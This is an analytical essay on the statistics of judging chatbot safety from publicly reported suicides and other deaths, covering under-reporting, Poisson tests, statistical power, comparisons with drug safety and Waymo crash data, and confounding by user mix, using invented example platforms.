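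Mengesha and colleagues give the mitigating label a weight of only 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. For self-driving cars, whose crashes companies must report under US law, the same method gave that label 91%. Reported incidents involving these cars fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025.

The 59% is calculated as if errors in the harm and exposure estimates were independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share. If the 0.15% were wrong by the same factor in both years, the error would cancel and the failure share would still fall from 60% to 33%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the failure shares taken from OpenAI's tests.

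### Can ChatGPT's percentages be applied to other platforms?

The US estimate assumes that users of every chatbot show signs of suicidal intent as often as ChatGPT's users do, and that all chatbots respond equally well. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, and the character platforms are popular with teenagers. ChatGPT's share of users also fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate depends on the assumption.

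Assuming that every platform has the same share of at-risk users causes limited error in the national total. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 153 million of the 243 million weekly US chatbot users. Applying a share of 0.15% to all platforms gives 365,000 people at risk each week. If the share on other platforms were half as high, the total would be 19% lower. If it were three times as high, the total would be 74% higher. These errors are sizeable, but exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025, and an error that stays constant over time has little effect on the trend.

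A comparison between platforms has no such protection, because the assumption removes the difference between them. If 0.15% applies to both A and B, their at-risk conversations are in the same proportion as their user-years, and B's bound is 6.7 times A's rate in either unit. Assuming that all chatbots fail equally often is even worse for this purpose, because the comparison is meant to find out which one is safer.

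The result of the invented example depends heavily on B's true share. Suppose that all 20 of A's reported deaths were suicides of people who had shown explicit signs of intent, and that A's weekly share is 0.15%. A then has 70 million at-risk conversations and 28 reported deaths per 100 million of them.

| B's weekly at-risk share (invented) | B's at-risk conversations | B's upper bound per 100 million | Compared with A's rate |
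|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 312,000 | 960 | 34 times as high |
| 0.15% | 1.56 million | 192 | 6.7 times as high |
| 1% | 10.4 million | 29 | about the same |
| 1.5% | 15.6 million | 19 | a third lower |

If B is mainly a programming tool, the top row may be closest to the truth, and we can learn almost nothing from B's lack of reported incidents about how it treats people in crisis. The bottom row may be closer if B is a companion app for lonely people, and the lack of reports is then real evidence in its favour.

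To find out which row applies, someone would have to measure the at-risk share on both platforms with the same definition and software. Each company's own figures would not be enough. If B's software flagged every mention of despair while A's flagged only stated plans, B would have a higher count of at-risk conversations and therefore a lower upper bound, even if the two chatbots treated people the same way.

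## How a harm becomes a public report, or does not

Even with a perfect measure of exposure, calculating the rate would require the number of deaths. How many deaths become public depends on much more than how dangerous the chatbot is.

### From a death to the public record

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her family searched her texts, voicemails and journals for an explanation. About six months later, her best friend thought to check her ChatGPT history, and they found long conversations with a therapist persona called Harry. Rottenberg had told it that she was going to kill herself, but had not confided in her human therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, explains in Hepburn's podcast interview *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log* that, at her age, it had not occurred to her to look for a chatbot log.

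A death has to get through several steps before anyone can count it:

1. Someone finds the conversation, which must still exist and be possible to open.
2. They decide that it had something to do with the death.
3. They tell a lawyer, a journalist or an official.
4. That person files a lawsuit, publishes a story or makes a statement that names the chatbot.
5. An incident database adds the case, if the count comes from a database.

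Reiley, a journalist for 32 years, made the case public by writing about her daughter's death in the New York Times. Many families would rather keep such a death private, and few could get an article into a national newspaper.

The reporting probability, q, is the chance that a harm becomes a reported incident. It can be low even if no single step is especially hard. If each of the first four steps succeeds half the time, q is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Killings probably have a higher q than suicides, because police search suspects' phones and prosecutors describe the findings in court.

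Reports also take time. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and the parents of a woman in Seattle who had a fatal seizure sued about eight months after hers. Suppose every report about the invented Platform B takes six months to appear. B's last six months of use cannot have produced any reports yet, so its clean record covers 15 million user-years instead of 20 million, and its upper bound rises from 15 to 20 reported deaths per 100 million user-years.

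The delay matters more for a platform that is growing fast. If Claude's mobile app grew steadily between Similarweb's estimates for August 2025 and August 2026, about four-fifths of that year's use fell in the second half. Most deaths that might have followed from that year's use would have had little time to become public.

### How many of B's users would have died anyway

The WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year in its global estimates. Adjusted for age, that is 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from an international suicide prevention association. If B's users died by suicide at this rate, the number of deaths over B's 20 million user-years would be

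20,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 1,780.

The true figure would depend on where the users lived. Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026) gives a rate of 10.4 per 100,000 for the European Union in 2023 and 18.8 for Lithuania, the highest in the bloc. These rates would imply about 2,080 and 3,760 deaths. The official figures are also uncertain. The WHO has to model the rates for countries that account for about 61% of suicides, and it warns that authorities often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Still, no plausible rate would bring the number close to zero.

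B's clean record therefore means that nobody publicly linked any of its users' suicides to B, and it cannot mean that there were none.

The gap is just as wide for real platforms. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the global rate, about 71,000 people in a group of that size would die by suicide each year, whatever the chatbot did. Public sources have linked 12 suicides to ChatGPT in total. That count alone can't show whether chatbots contribute to very few suicides or to many that nobody notices.

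These base rates are also a reason for some caution about Platform A's 20 reported deaths, because families will sometimes find conversations about suicide even if the chatbot made no difference or helped for a while.

Now suppose that B contributed to 18 of its users' 1,780 suicides, about 1%, meaning that those 18 people would not have died when they did without it. If each of these deaths has a 5% chance of becoming public, the probability that none does is

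0.95^18 = 0.40.

B would have no reported incidents 40% of the time, despite having contributed to 18 deaths. If 18 is the long-run average instead of the exact number, the Poisson formula gives 41%.

### Correcting the upper bound

The earlier upper bound of 15 per 100 million user-years applies to reported deaths. To get a bound on all the deaths to which B contributed, we have to include q in the formula. If λ is now the rate of contributed deaths, the expected number of reported deaths is qλE instead of λE, and the bound becomes

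λ = 2.996/(qE), or roughly 3/(qE).

Multiplying by E gives the number of contributed deaths that B's record allows, which is about 3/q.

| Reporting probability q | Contributed deaths allowed by B's zero (invented example) | Upper bound per 100 million user-years | Share of B's 1,780 expected suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 15 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 60 | 300 | 3.4% |
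| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 17% |

If q is 5%, B's record is compatible with up to 60 deaths to which B contributed over its two years, or 30 a year. The last column assumes that all of these deaths were suicides.

The formula allows for some deaths being more likely than others to become public, in which case q is the average chance across all the deaths the chatbot contributed to. But it also assumes that one report does not make another more likely, and this assumption is probably false for chatbots. When a lawsuit makes the news, other bereaved families may check their relatives' phones.

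For a platform with no reports, the relevant q is the one that applies before the first case becomes public. Suppose q is 2% before that and 10% afterwards. Platform B has had no public case, so its q is still 2%, and its zero reports are consistent with up to 150 deaths to which it contributed. Estimating q from a platform with many lawsuits would make the bound for B much too low.

A low q matters less when comparing two platforms if it is equally low on both. If q is 5% for both A and B, A's 20 reported deaths imply about 400 deaths that A contributed to, and B's upper bound is still 6.7 times A's rate. If q is 20% for A and 5% for B, A's 20 reports imply only 100 deaths, or 11 per 100 million user-years, and B's upper bound is 27 times A's rate.

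A difference in q can also make one platform look safer than another. If B were as dangerous as A but its deaths became public only a quarter as often, its expected number of reported deaths would fall from 0.44 to 0.11.

### What drug safety suggests about q

There is no good estimate of q for chatbots. The closest well-studied comparison is with medicines, where doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a regulator.

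*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median unreported share was 94%, which corresponds to a q of 6%. The middle half of the results corresponds to a q between 2% and 18%, which for B would allow from 17 to 150 contributed deaths.

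The evidence is mixed on whether serious harms are reported much more often than harms in general. Some studies in general practice found that 20% of serious drug reactions reached the reporting system, compared with 5% of all reactions. In hospitals, only about 5% of serious reactions did. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median reporting rate was 15%.

Reporting can also vary greatly between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At a single centre in Australia, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The settings are very different, but the numbers suggest that q depends heavily on who is monitoring for harm.

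The reporting rate for chatbots could be higher than for medicines, because a death attracts more attention than a rash and families can win compensation in court. It could also be lower. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows that the patient is taking it and has an official form for reporting problems, but after a suicide, nobody may know that the person confided in a chatbot. The 5% used here is only an illustration, but the evidence from medicine shows that it isn't an extreme assumption.

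Researchers could estimate q for chatbots by the same method. They could take a random sample of suicides, ask families or coroners for access to the devices of the people who died, and check how many of the relevant cases had already become public.

Such a study could also reveal more about a small platform than its clean record does. Suppose researchers reviewed the conversations of 100 randomly chosen B users who had died by suicide and found that B had contributed to none of the deaths. By the rule of three, the upper bound on deaths to which B contributed would be 3% of the 1,780, or about 53. B's whole record over 20 million user-years gives a bound of 60 when q is 5%. The difficulties would be identifying B's users among the dead, obtaining consent and judging whether a conversation contributed.

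### Why q differs between platforms

Publicity is the most obvious influence on whether a harm gets reported. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received only 14 reports about the active ingredient since 1973. By the end of August 2008, it had received 663 reports about the new tablets, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. Of these, 622 came after newspapers and television covered patients' concerns that June.

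Tests found that the new tablets contained the listed ingredients and the same amount of hormone as the old ones. The reports also followed local coverage. Three regions where newspapers covered the story extensively had 22% of the population but 41% of the reports. Auckland, where media coverage was lighter, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. Although the tablets were the same, the three regions had about 3.6 times as many reports per person as Auckland.

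Many of these reports probably blamed the tablets for unrelated symptoms. Publicity can therefore add mistaken reports as well as reveal real harm, and both effects would make a famous chatbot look worse than an obscure one. Drug researchers call the rise in reports of well-known harms notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, says that people may be more willing to report suicidality than less conspicuous problems.

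But publicity does not always increase reporting. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports to the FDA, the US drug regulator, after real safety alerts and after sham alerts used as a control. Among 100 drugs, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. The researchers concluded that FDA alerts had little effect on most reporting.

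Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, tested whether law firms drive up reports by advertising for clients. They analysed 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs over one year. The number of reports had no significant relationship with the amount of television advertising, but it did rise with media coverage, Google searches and FDA safety actions. Some of the causation could run the other way, since a surge in reports is itself news. Tippett and Chen also note that a drug without publicity may look too safe beside one that features heavily in lawyers' advertising. Platform B could likewise look too safe beside Platform A if only A were famous.

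The result on advertising may not carry over to chatbots. Patients can report a side effect to the FDA without a lawyer, but the public often first learns from a lawsuit that someone who died had been confiding in a chatbot. In November 2025, three months after the Raines sued OpenAI, two organisations that specialise in such cases, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed suits over several deaths from that summer. Without those suits, some of the deaths might never have been publicly linked to a chatbot. A family whose relative used a less familiar chatbot may not find a lawyer who knows how to bring the case.

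Whether a harm is publicly reported also depends on language and location. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news stories contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few gradual or widespread harms. About 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, while most of the known chatbot cases come from North America. The one recorded death linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, happened in Wales. This is only one case, but it would be surprising if a chatbot used mainly in China had its only serious incident in Britain.

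A platform's design can also affect q without affecting safety. Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations were still there six months after she died. If ChatGPT had deleted them after 30 days, her family would not have found them. If a chatbot runs entirely on the user's computer, no company has a copy of the conversations for a lawyer to demand. Privacy features like these may be good for users, but they also make it easier for a platform to have no reported incidents.

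The FDA has long dealt with these problems, and it warns that people cannot use its reports to estimate how often side effects occur. In March 2026 it moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (Fiscus, 2026, *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). Visitors must first accept a disclaimer, which Reed Smith's *FDA Launching Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System* reproduces in full. According to the disclaimer, the data alone cannot be used to "compare event rates between products", and true rates are unknown because of under-reporting and missing information about use.

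The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about drugs and biological products, and the law requires manufacturers to submit the ones they learn of. The chatbot record contains a few dozen deaths, most of them known through lawsuits and news stories. If the FDA's data cannot support a comparison between two drugs, the much sparser chatbot record is a poor basis for ranking two platforms.

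### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could make more harms public and reduce the differences in q between platforms. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain events or data. None of them provides for a public count of the deaths linked to each platform, along with how much people use it.

| Law | Applies from | What companies must report | What becomes public |
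|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | No required publication of reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | No required publication of reports |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No individual reports; the state compiles anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
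| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026, with annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Number of referrals to crisis services, and safety protocols | The state posts the reported data online |
| New York RAISE Act | 2027 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No required publication of reports |

The EU's rules come closest to covering individual deaths. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a person's death, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify. Article 55 applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

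Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. A chatbot used for ordinary conversation will often fall outside this category. The EU has also delayed the main high-risk rules through an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before then.

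Mengesha and colleagues criticise the original arrangement because reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. The July amendment partly addresses the division of reports among authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive serious incident reports. This could eventually let the Office compare companies such as OpenAI and Google, but outsiders still would not see the counts.

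California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. The laws mainly cover disasters and loss of control, so one user's suicide would not normally trigger a report, and a company could comply with both laws even if its chatbot contributed to many separate deaths.

As enacted in October 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number could roughly measure how many conversations involve suicide risk, which companies rarely publish. But the law does not require operators to report deaths or total use, and a chatbot that gives out a helpline number at every mention of sadness would produce more referrals than one that does so only when a user describes an explicit suicide plan.

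Even a law that covered every death would miss many, because a company can report only what it knows. A self-driving car's sensors can detect a crash, but when a chatbot user stops writing, the company usually can't tell whether the person has died, recovered or moved to a competitor. It may learn of a death only when the family finds the conversation, the step that held up Rottenberg's case for six months, and then contacts the company.

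## When zero at one platform differs from a count at another by more than chance

In the invented example, Platform A has 20 reported deaths in 900 million user-years and Platform B has none in 20 million. So far, B's upper bound has come from B's record alone, and the comparison has treated A's observed rate as exact. But A's count is also partly due to chance, so a proper test has to allow for chance on both platforms.

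### An exact test

Suppose that A and B have the same rate of reported deaths per user-year. A report is then equally likely to come from any of the 920 million user-years on the two platforms, so the chance that it comes from B is B's share of the exposure:

20 ÷ 920 = 2.2%.

If the reports are independent, the probability that all k of them miss B is (1 − share)^k. For A's 20 reports, that is

(900/920)^20 = 0.64.

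If B were exactly as dangerous as A, it would still have zero reported incidents 64% of the time. This is the p-value of the comparison, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 5%.

The test treats the total number of reports as fixed and uses only how they divide between the platforms, so nobody has to know the true rate. Przyborowski and Wilenski published it in 1940 with an example about clover seed, retold in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004). A 100-gram sample taken before shipping contained no seeds of a weed called dodder. When the sack arrived, the buyer took another 100-gram sample and found three. If dodder was equally common in the seed both samples came from, the chance that all three dodder seeds would turn up in the second sample is (1/2)^3, or 12.5%. The buyer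 wanted to detect a difference in either direction, which doubles the p-value to 25%, so finding three seeds against none was weak evidence that anything had changed.

The test also casts doubt on a hospital example from Quigley and colleagues. A hospital had two complications in about 500 feeding tube insertions, changed its procedure, and then had none in the next 125. Their formula for estimating a risk after zero events gives 0.32% for the new procedure, compared with 0.4% for the old one, which they take to suggest that the risk fell. But if the new procedure made no difference, the probability that both complications would happen among the first 500 insertions is (500/625)^2, or 0.64 again, so the hospital had as little reason to credit its new procedure as we have to credit B's design.

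Statisticians have criticised the exact test for being too cautious. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, found in simulations that it gives false positives less often than its stated 5%, which makes real differences harder to detect. One remedy, the mid-p correction, counts only half the probability of the observed result. For A and B it gives a p-value of 0.32. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose a different test, which estimates the common rate and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts at least as uneven as the observed pair. It reduces the clover buyer's p-value from 25% to 9%, and for A and B it also gives about 0.32. The choice of test matters in borderline cases, but 0.32 is far above the 0.05 threshold.

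### How much more dangerous B could be

A p-value of 0.64 doesn't show that the platforms are equally safe. To find out which differences the data allow, let r be the rate ratio, meaning B's rate divided by A's. B's expected share of the reports is then 20r ÷ (900 + 20r), which simplifies to r ÷ (45 + r). The upper bound is the value of r at which all 20 reports would miss B only 5% of the time:

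(45 ÷ (45 + r))^20 = 0.05, so r = 45 × (0.05^(−1/20) − 1) = 7.3.

B could therefore be up to 7.3 times as dangerous as A per user-year. It could also be perfectly safe, since a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of zero.

The figure of 7.3 is slightly higher than the earlier 6.7 because it allows for the possibility that A's true rate is, by chance, below its observed rate. More data about A would lower the bound on the ratio only slightly, to 6.7 if A had the same observed rate over an unlimited number of user-years.

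The Smaller record limits how precise the comparison can be, and in our example that record is B's. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, demonstrates this with its own crash data. It compares its 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, over 71.1 million miles, with a human crash rate, and varies how many miles of human driving that rate is based on. Beyond 100 million miles of human driving, more data hardly changes the uncertainty.

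The test also requires independent reports. If A's 20 deaths came from only 12 separate incidents, the test should use 12, which raises the p-value to 0.77 and the bound on the rate ratio to 12.8. This is realistic, since the 33 deaths linked to ChatGPT came from 21 cases.

### What would make the zero significant

B's zero would become significant if B had far more use and still no reported deaths. With A's record unchanged, the required exposure E, in millions of user-years, satisfies

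(900 ÷ (900 + E))^20 = 0.05, so E = 145.

B would need about 145 million user-years, roughly seven times its current total. The earlier figure of 135 million was lower because it was calculated as if A's rate were known.

With B's exposure fixed at 20 million user-years, the difference would also be statistically significant if A had many more reports, at least 137. The table shows how the comparison depends on A's count.

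| Reported deaths at A in 900 million user-years (invented) | Chance that all miss B if the rates are equal | Upper bound on the rate ratio, B to A | User-years B would need for a significant zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 37 | 739 million |
| 20 | 64% | 7.3 | 145 million |
| 50 | 33% | 2.8 | 56 million |
| 137 | 4.9% | just under 1 | 20 million |

With the mid-p correction, the thresholds for A and B would be 110 million user-years or 105 reports.

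The same calculation can be used for a rough check on Claude, the best-known chatbot with no publicly linked deaths. Claude would need at least 15% as much exposure as ChatGPT over the same period for the difference between its zero and ChatGPT's 21 cases to be statistically significant. Public estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had 22% as many monthly users as ChatGPT in May 2026. But Claude's mobile app had about 52 million user-years in the year to August 2026, about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 950 million, although this leaves out people who used Claude only on the web.

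A share of 5% gives a p-value of about 0.36, while 22% gives about 0.02. The true share over the whole period is probably well below 22%, because that figure describes a month late in Claude's growth. The public data therefore can't show that Claude's record differs from ChatGPT's by more than chance, even if we ignore differences in who uses each chatbot and how often harms become public.

### Whether the test could have found a difference

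The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. A test with low power will usually find no significant difference whether or not the platforms differ.

The test has almost no power to detect a difference between A and B, even if B is perfectly safe. B's count would then be zero, but the difference would be significant only if A had at least 137 reports. If A's true rate is the one we observed, its expected number of reports is 20, and the chance of 137 or more is negligible.

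Waiting for B's clean record to grow is not a reliable solution either. If B's true rate were half of A's, its expected number of reported deaths over 145 million user-years would be 1.6, and it would have only a 20% chance of having none. Even at a tenth of A's rate, B would have a 28% chance of at least one report before its record was long enough to distinguish its rate from A's.

A better test would allow for some deaths at B and check whether there were fewer than expected. To find how many reports it needs, let p₀ be B's expected share of all reports if the two rates are equal, and p₁ its share if B's rate is half of A's. By the normal approximation, which replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve, the total number of reports needed is

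n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to a power of 80%.

| Detecting a rate at B that is half of A's (invented example) | Equal exposure | A and B's actual split |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of reports if the rates are equal (p₀) | 50% | 2.17% |
| B's share if its rate is half of A's (p₁) | 33.3% | 1.10% |
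| Reports needed in total | 54 | about 930 |
| User-years needed in total, at A's observed rate | 3.2 billion | 42 billion |

At the actual split, 930 reports are necessary because so few of them would involve B. The test has to distinguish between about 20 expected reports at B if the platforms were equally dangerous and about 10 if B were twice as safe. Collecting 930 reports would take about 46 times as much use of each platform as there has been so far.

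The normal approximation becomes less accurate as counts fall. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several calculations for self-driving cars on these grounds and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The effect is small here, since exact calculations with 54 or 930 reports give a power of about 77% instead of 80%.

Medical studies can often avoid this problem because they have more balanced groups and more events. Gu and colleagues use an example from a 1985 study of hormone treatment after menopause. Women who took hormones had 30 cases of heart disease in about 54,300 person-years, and women who did not had 60 cases in about 51,500. If the rates were equal, we would expect 46 cases among the hormone users. The exact test gives a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. The test does not show whether the hormones were responsible or whether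 healthier women were more likely to take them.

### When one platform's harms are easier to find

The exact test compares rates of reported deaths. To compare the deaths themselves, it also has to allow for different reporting probabilities.

Suppose that deaths to which A contributed are twice as likely to become public as those to which B contributed. If both platforms cause harm equally often, each user-year on B now produces half as many reports as one on A. For the purposes of the test, B's 20 million user-years count as only 10 million, and the probability that all 20 reports miss B is

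(900/910)^20 = 0.80.

The upper bound on the ratio of harms doubles from 7.3 to 14.5. B would also need twice as much exposure for its zero to be significant, about 291 million user-years instead of 145 million.

If we ignored the difference in reporting, we could be confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose B had 145 million user-years and still no reports. The p-value would be 5%, and journalists might call B significantly safer. But if B's deaths were half as likely as A's to become public, a platform as harmful as A would have no reports 21% of the time.

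More data doesn't remove this error. If both platforms had 100 times as much use and B's reported rate settled at half of A's, the difference in reports would be real and highly statistically significant, but the two chatbots could still be contributing to deaths at the same rate.

The same adjustment makes Claude's record less informative. If harms involving Claude are half as likely to become public as those involving ChatGPT, Claude would need about 31% of ChatGPT's exposure, rather than 15%, for its zero to differ from ChatGPT's count by more than chance. Both estimates above are below 31%.

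### Choosing the cleanest platform afterwards

The p-value of 0.64 is valid only if we chose B before looking at its record. But people often look at the records of several chatbots and then ask why one has no reported deaths.

If ten platforms each had B's 20 million user-years and were exactly as dangerous as A, the expected number of reported deaths on each would be 0.44, and each would have a 64% chance of having none. About six of the ten would have no reported deaths, and the chance that all ten would have at least one is about 1 in 28,000. Someone looking for a platform with no reported deaths would almost certainly find one, and could then plausibly but wrongly credit its training methods or company culture.

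Choosing afterwards causes problems for larger platforms too. Suppose that each of the ten had enough exposure for a zero to give a p-value of 5%. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one platform had a clean record by luck would be

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, each comparison has to use a 0.5% significance level. B would then need 273 million user-years without a reported death. At its current exposure, the upper bound on its rate ratio would rise from 7.3 to 13.6.

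The correction has to count all ten platforms that someone could have picked, not only the six with no reported incidents. Colombi and colleagues give a similar warning about kinds of event. For real chatbots, it is hard to decide how many platforms to count. The list might include five famous assistants or hundreds of companion apps, and most small apps have no reported incidents but nobody has thought to publicise that.

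The choice of Platform A can be biased in the same way. If we compare the platform with the best record to the one with the worst, luck has probably widened the gap between them. Critics may also choose a period that begins just before a cluster of deaths, while a company may start counting the day after the last death linked to its platform.

The simplest remedy is to name the platforms, the kind of death and the period in advance, and count only deaths that happen afterwards. For example, someone impressed by B's record today could predict that B will have a lower rate than A over the next three years, and test that prediction on those three years alone. With exposures like these, the test would still have very little power, but its p-value would be valid.

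### What self-driving cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars have much better safety data than chatbots do, and their history shows how long it can take to reach a conclusion about deaths. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated the minimum of 275 million miles without a death, as well as how far the cars would have to drive to prove that they were better than human drivers. They repeated both calculations for less serious outcomes.

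| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to detect a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the cars need to drive only about a seventieth as far to support the same conclusion about injuries. The size of the improvement matters even more. Detecting a death rate 5% below the human rate, instead of 20% below, would take 215 billion miles.

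These figures are optimistic in one respect, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known. That rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

#### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the 275 million in the 2016 calculation. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

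Chance can't plausibly explain the differences in crash counts behind these percentages. At the human rate, we would expect about 1,020 injury crashes over this distance, compared with about 180 at Waymo's rate. For crashes causing serious injury or death, we would expect 58 at the human rate and about three at Waymo's.

Deaths alone provide much less data to compare. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. A fleet with the same risk would have none 5.2% of the time, so even zero deaths would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. With one death, the p-value would be about 0.20, and the fleet would need around 435 million miles to show that its rate was no higher than the human one.

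The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes motorways, motorcycles and places where the company does not operate. Waymo advises against using that rate and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. For now, it points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the simulations being realistic.

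#### The published comparisons

Researchers could draw a conclusion about injuries much earlier. A 2024 study by Waymo's researchers, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes over only 7.1 million miles. Over that distance, one would expect about 27 injury crashes at the human rate Waymo now uses, but only 0.08 deaths at the national rate.

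A peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used a larger record of 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Dividing the record this way requires far more data because each type includes only some of the crashes.

Both studies came from the company whose cars they assessed, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, published one in July 2026, titled *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury result is close to Waymo's own.

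Smaller samples give less certain results, as the figures for individual cities show. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, so the Austin figure alone is weak evidence that the cars perform worse there.

IIHS also had to account for unequal reporting. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while self-driving car companies had to report even minor scrapes from 2021 to 2024, the study period. The researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged, and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the self-driving cars look much more dangerous than they were.

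Even this careful study could calculate a rate for only one company. Ten of the crashes that met the police-reporting standard involved vehicles from Zoox, another self-driving car developer. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Zoox does not publish its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ten crashes is a good record.

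## Different users and different uses

A very low p-value would make luck an unlikely explanation for the gap between two platforms' records. It would not show that one platform is better designed, because the two may serve different people.

### Identical designs with unequal records

Two more invented platforms, C and D, run the same model with the same safeguards, and each has a billion user-years of use. On both, the rate of reported deaths is 1 per 100 million user-years for ordinary users and 50 per 100 million for vulnerable heavy users, such as people with severe depression who talk to the chatbot for hours every night. Vulnerable heavy users account for 10% of C's use and 1% of D's.

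| | Platform C (invented) | Platform D (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9 deaths in 900 million user-years | 10 deaths in 990 million user-years |
| Vulnerable heavy users | 50 deaths in 100 million user-years | 5 deaths in 10 million user-years |
| Overall rate per 100 million user-years | 5.9 | 1.5 |

C's overall rate is four times D's, although any given person would be equally safe on either platform. The difference comes from confounding, which occurs when another factor, here the user mix, affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. Luck doesn't explain it, since the exact test on these counts gives a p-value far below 0.001, and more data would push it lower.

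Confounding can even reverse a comparison. If C's developer improved the model and halved both rates, C's rate would be half of D's for every kind of user. But C's overall rate would be about 3 per 100 million, still twice D's.

The 50-fold difference between users is invented, but there is some evidence that vulnerable people fare worse on the same chatbot. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a companion platform with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. They measured depression, loneliness and social anxiety in 102 adults, who then used the platform daily for a week. People with low scores stayed fairly stable. The more vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the chatbot, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped.

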